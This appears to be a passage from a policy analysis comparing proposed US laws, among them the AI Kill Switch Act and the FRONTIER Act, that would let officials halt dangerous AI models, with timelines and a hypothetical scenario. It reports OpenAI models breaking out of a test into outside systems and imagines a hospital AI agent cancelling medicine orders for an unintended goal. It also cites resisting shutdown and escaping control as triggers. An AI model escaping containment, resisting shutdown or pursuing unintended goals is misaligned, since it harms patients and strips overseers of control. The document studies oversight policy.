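*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic and the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill's text has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in is therefore unlikely to have shaped the wording, though it may have given the sponsors a better argument for the bill.

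The bill's wording fits the break-in badly. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. Some exclusion makes sense, because otherwise developers would have to report their own successful tests as incidents. But OpenAI's models broke out of a test, so the government could argue that the test ended when they left the controlled environment, while OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of it. A sentence ending the exclusion when a model reaches outside systems would settle the question.

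The bill would not clearly have covered the June dispute either, because nobody had reported deaths or major damage and Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown.

Another member, Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, sought in August to add containment language to a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

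### Orders issued before the harm

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The bill's July 22 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce act before anything had gone wrong, by suspending or restricting a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would extend to models that a developer was still building or using only internally.

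The danger must be much larger than under the Kill Switch Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office gives a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, nearly the same as in California's and New York's reporting laws. The model would have to contribute by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that the government would learn about many smaller incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody.

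The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The order would lapse seven days after that decision, and after 45 days at the latest. A company that requested a hearing immediately could therefore wait up to 37 days for the order to lapse.

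To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The secretary also could not get around the time limit by issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts.

| | Grid power, section 215A | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president, then the energy secretary | The secretary of homeland security | The secretary of commerce |
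| Danger that has not yet caused an incident | Covered if imminent | Not covered | Covered if imminent and catastrophic |
| Longest first order | 15 days | No limit | 45 days |
| Extension | 15 days at a time, with a new presidential determination | Not needed | A 90-day final order, renewable with new findings |
| Notice to Congress | Promptly | A report with no deadline | Within 3 days |
| Confirming vote | None | None | None |

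A company would get into court sooner under the Kill Switch Act than under the FRONTIER text, which bars courts, with one exception, from reviewing a provisional order until a final order replaces it. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a company might lose six weeks of business without a judge examining the reasons.

Trahan has since revised the bill and, according to Targeted News Service, released a summary of the new version on November 19. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally joined the bill. They compare it with two proposals that would control models before release as well as in an emergency.

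Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get a government license before releasing an advanced model. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, whereas under an emergency power it would stay on. But licensing cannot replace an emergency power, because a model may turn out to be dangerous after the government has approved it.

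The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also promised "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

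According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. For much of that time, the secretary could halt a model but might lack the evaluators to tell whether it was dangerous. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the government cannot build such expertise in days or even months. Congress could shorten the wait by funding evaluators before it settles the rest of the bill.

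Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. It would let a judge in Washington decide whether to halt a model, but only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

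### One weekend in August under three laws

Suppose Congress is in its August recess. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an AI agent that many hospitals use starts canceling medicine orders in pursuit of a goal its developer never intended. By 6 a.m. on Saturday, officials have identified the model. The company offers to suspend some accounts but refuses to shut the model down because other customers depend on it.

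The table covers three legal regimes. In the first, the government has no suitable power and asks for a new statute, which one senator opposes. The second is H.R. 9917 as drafted. The third has the same trigger as H.R. 9917, but the order ends after seven days unless Congress passes a joint resolution to continue it. In all three, members need until Monday at noon to return, and 60 senators support the government.

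| Hours since the harm began | New statute, one senator objecting | H.R. 9917 as drafted | Order that lapses after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (Saturday, 6 a.m.) | President asks for the power and leaders recall Congress | Secretary consults two other officials | Secretary consults, and leaders recall Congress |
| 14 (Saturday, 8 a.m.) | Lawyers are drafting the bill | Secretary orders a shutdown | Secretary orders a shutdown |
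| 62 (Monday, 8 a.m.) | Members are traveling | Company's last chance to ask for reconsideration | Members are traveling |
| 66 (Monday, noon) | Congress meets, and the senator objects | Order continues | Congress takes up the resolution |
| 171 (next Friday, 9 p.m.) | President signs the law and officials order a shutdown | Order continues | Congress has 11 hours left |
| 182 (next Saturday, 8 a.m.) | Order continues | Deadline for answering a request made at hour 62 | Order lapses unless the resolution is law |

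Either standing power stops the model 157 hours (about six and a half days) earlier than the new statute. If no senator had objected, Congress could have passed the statute on Monday and the president could have signed it by 9 p.m., 61 hours after the standing powers took effect. Most of that delay comes from the recess. With a standby bill, the lawyers would not have to do their work over the weekend, but members would still have to travel.

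The seven-day order is as fast as H.R. 9917 at the start, but the vote to confirm it could come too late. One senator could delay that vote until Friday, and a larger group could delay it past the deadline unless the law itself limited debate.

Suppose the company fixes the fault on Tuesday. Under H.R. 9917, its 48 hours to ask for reconsideration ended on Monday morning. The secretary could still lift the order voluntarily, but the company has no right to a new decision under the bill and might have to sue. The July FRONTIER text handles this better because the secretary would have to state in the order what would end it, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

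The timing changes again if an engineer warns the government at noon on Friday, six hours before the first canceled order. Officials could use H.R. 9917 only if they could show that the model was already pursuing an unintended goal or hiding something. Under the FRONTIER text, they could act on the warning itself if they judged that at least 50 people might die or be seriously injured.

### The case against a standing power

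The main objection is that officials could use an emergency power when there is no emergency. For example, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which is older than section 215A, lets the energy secretary order power plants to run in an emergency arising from a shortage of electricity "or other causes". Officials had mostly used it briefly, during heat waves and storms. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, eight days before its planned closure. The department renewed the 90-day order in August and November. Michigan's attorney general argued in court that there was no emergency.

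No president used section 215A in its first ten years. There may have been no suitable attack, but its trigger is also harder to apply beyond its intended purpose because it lists the types of event that qualify and requires the president's signature. H.R. 9917 is more like the older provision, since its loss-of-control trigger could cover many ordinary software failures. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the outline of the SAFE AI Act because "serious and immediate danger" does not specify what evidence officials would need.

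Officials could also benefit from the power without using it. A company facing an indefinite shutdown of its main product would probably make concessions, as Anthropic did in June. Congress might never learn of a bargain struck to avoid an order, because both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER text require reports only on orders the government issues.

Supporters reply that the government already improvises such powers, and Bullock points out that the June order gave Anthropic no due process. Officials looking for a better legal basis would have few choices. Lawfare shortlisted three existing laws that might let a president require vetting of models, and thought it could dismiss two fairly easily. A law designed for AI could at least require written reasons, a hearing and an end date.

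That reply works only if the new law replaces improvisation rather than adding another option. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan describes the July FRONTIER text as the exclusive way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who ignored that would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, the category in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. But the government could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, and use export law again. H.R. 9917 has no exclusivity clause.

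Opponents of a standing power could support a public standby bill instead. Committees could hold hearings on it, companies could point out its mistakes, and no official could threaten anyone with it before it became law. In the August example, though, the hospitals would have to wait until Monday night at the earliest, and one senator could delay that until Friday.
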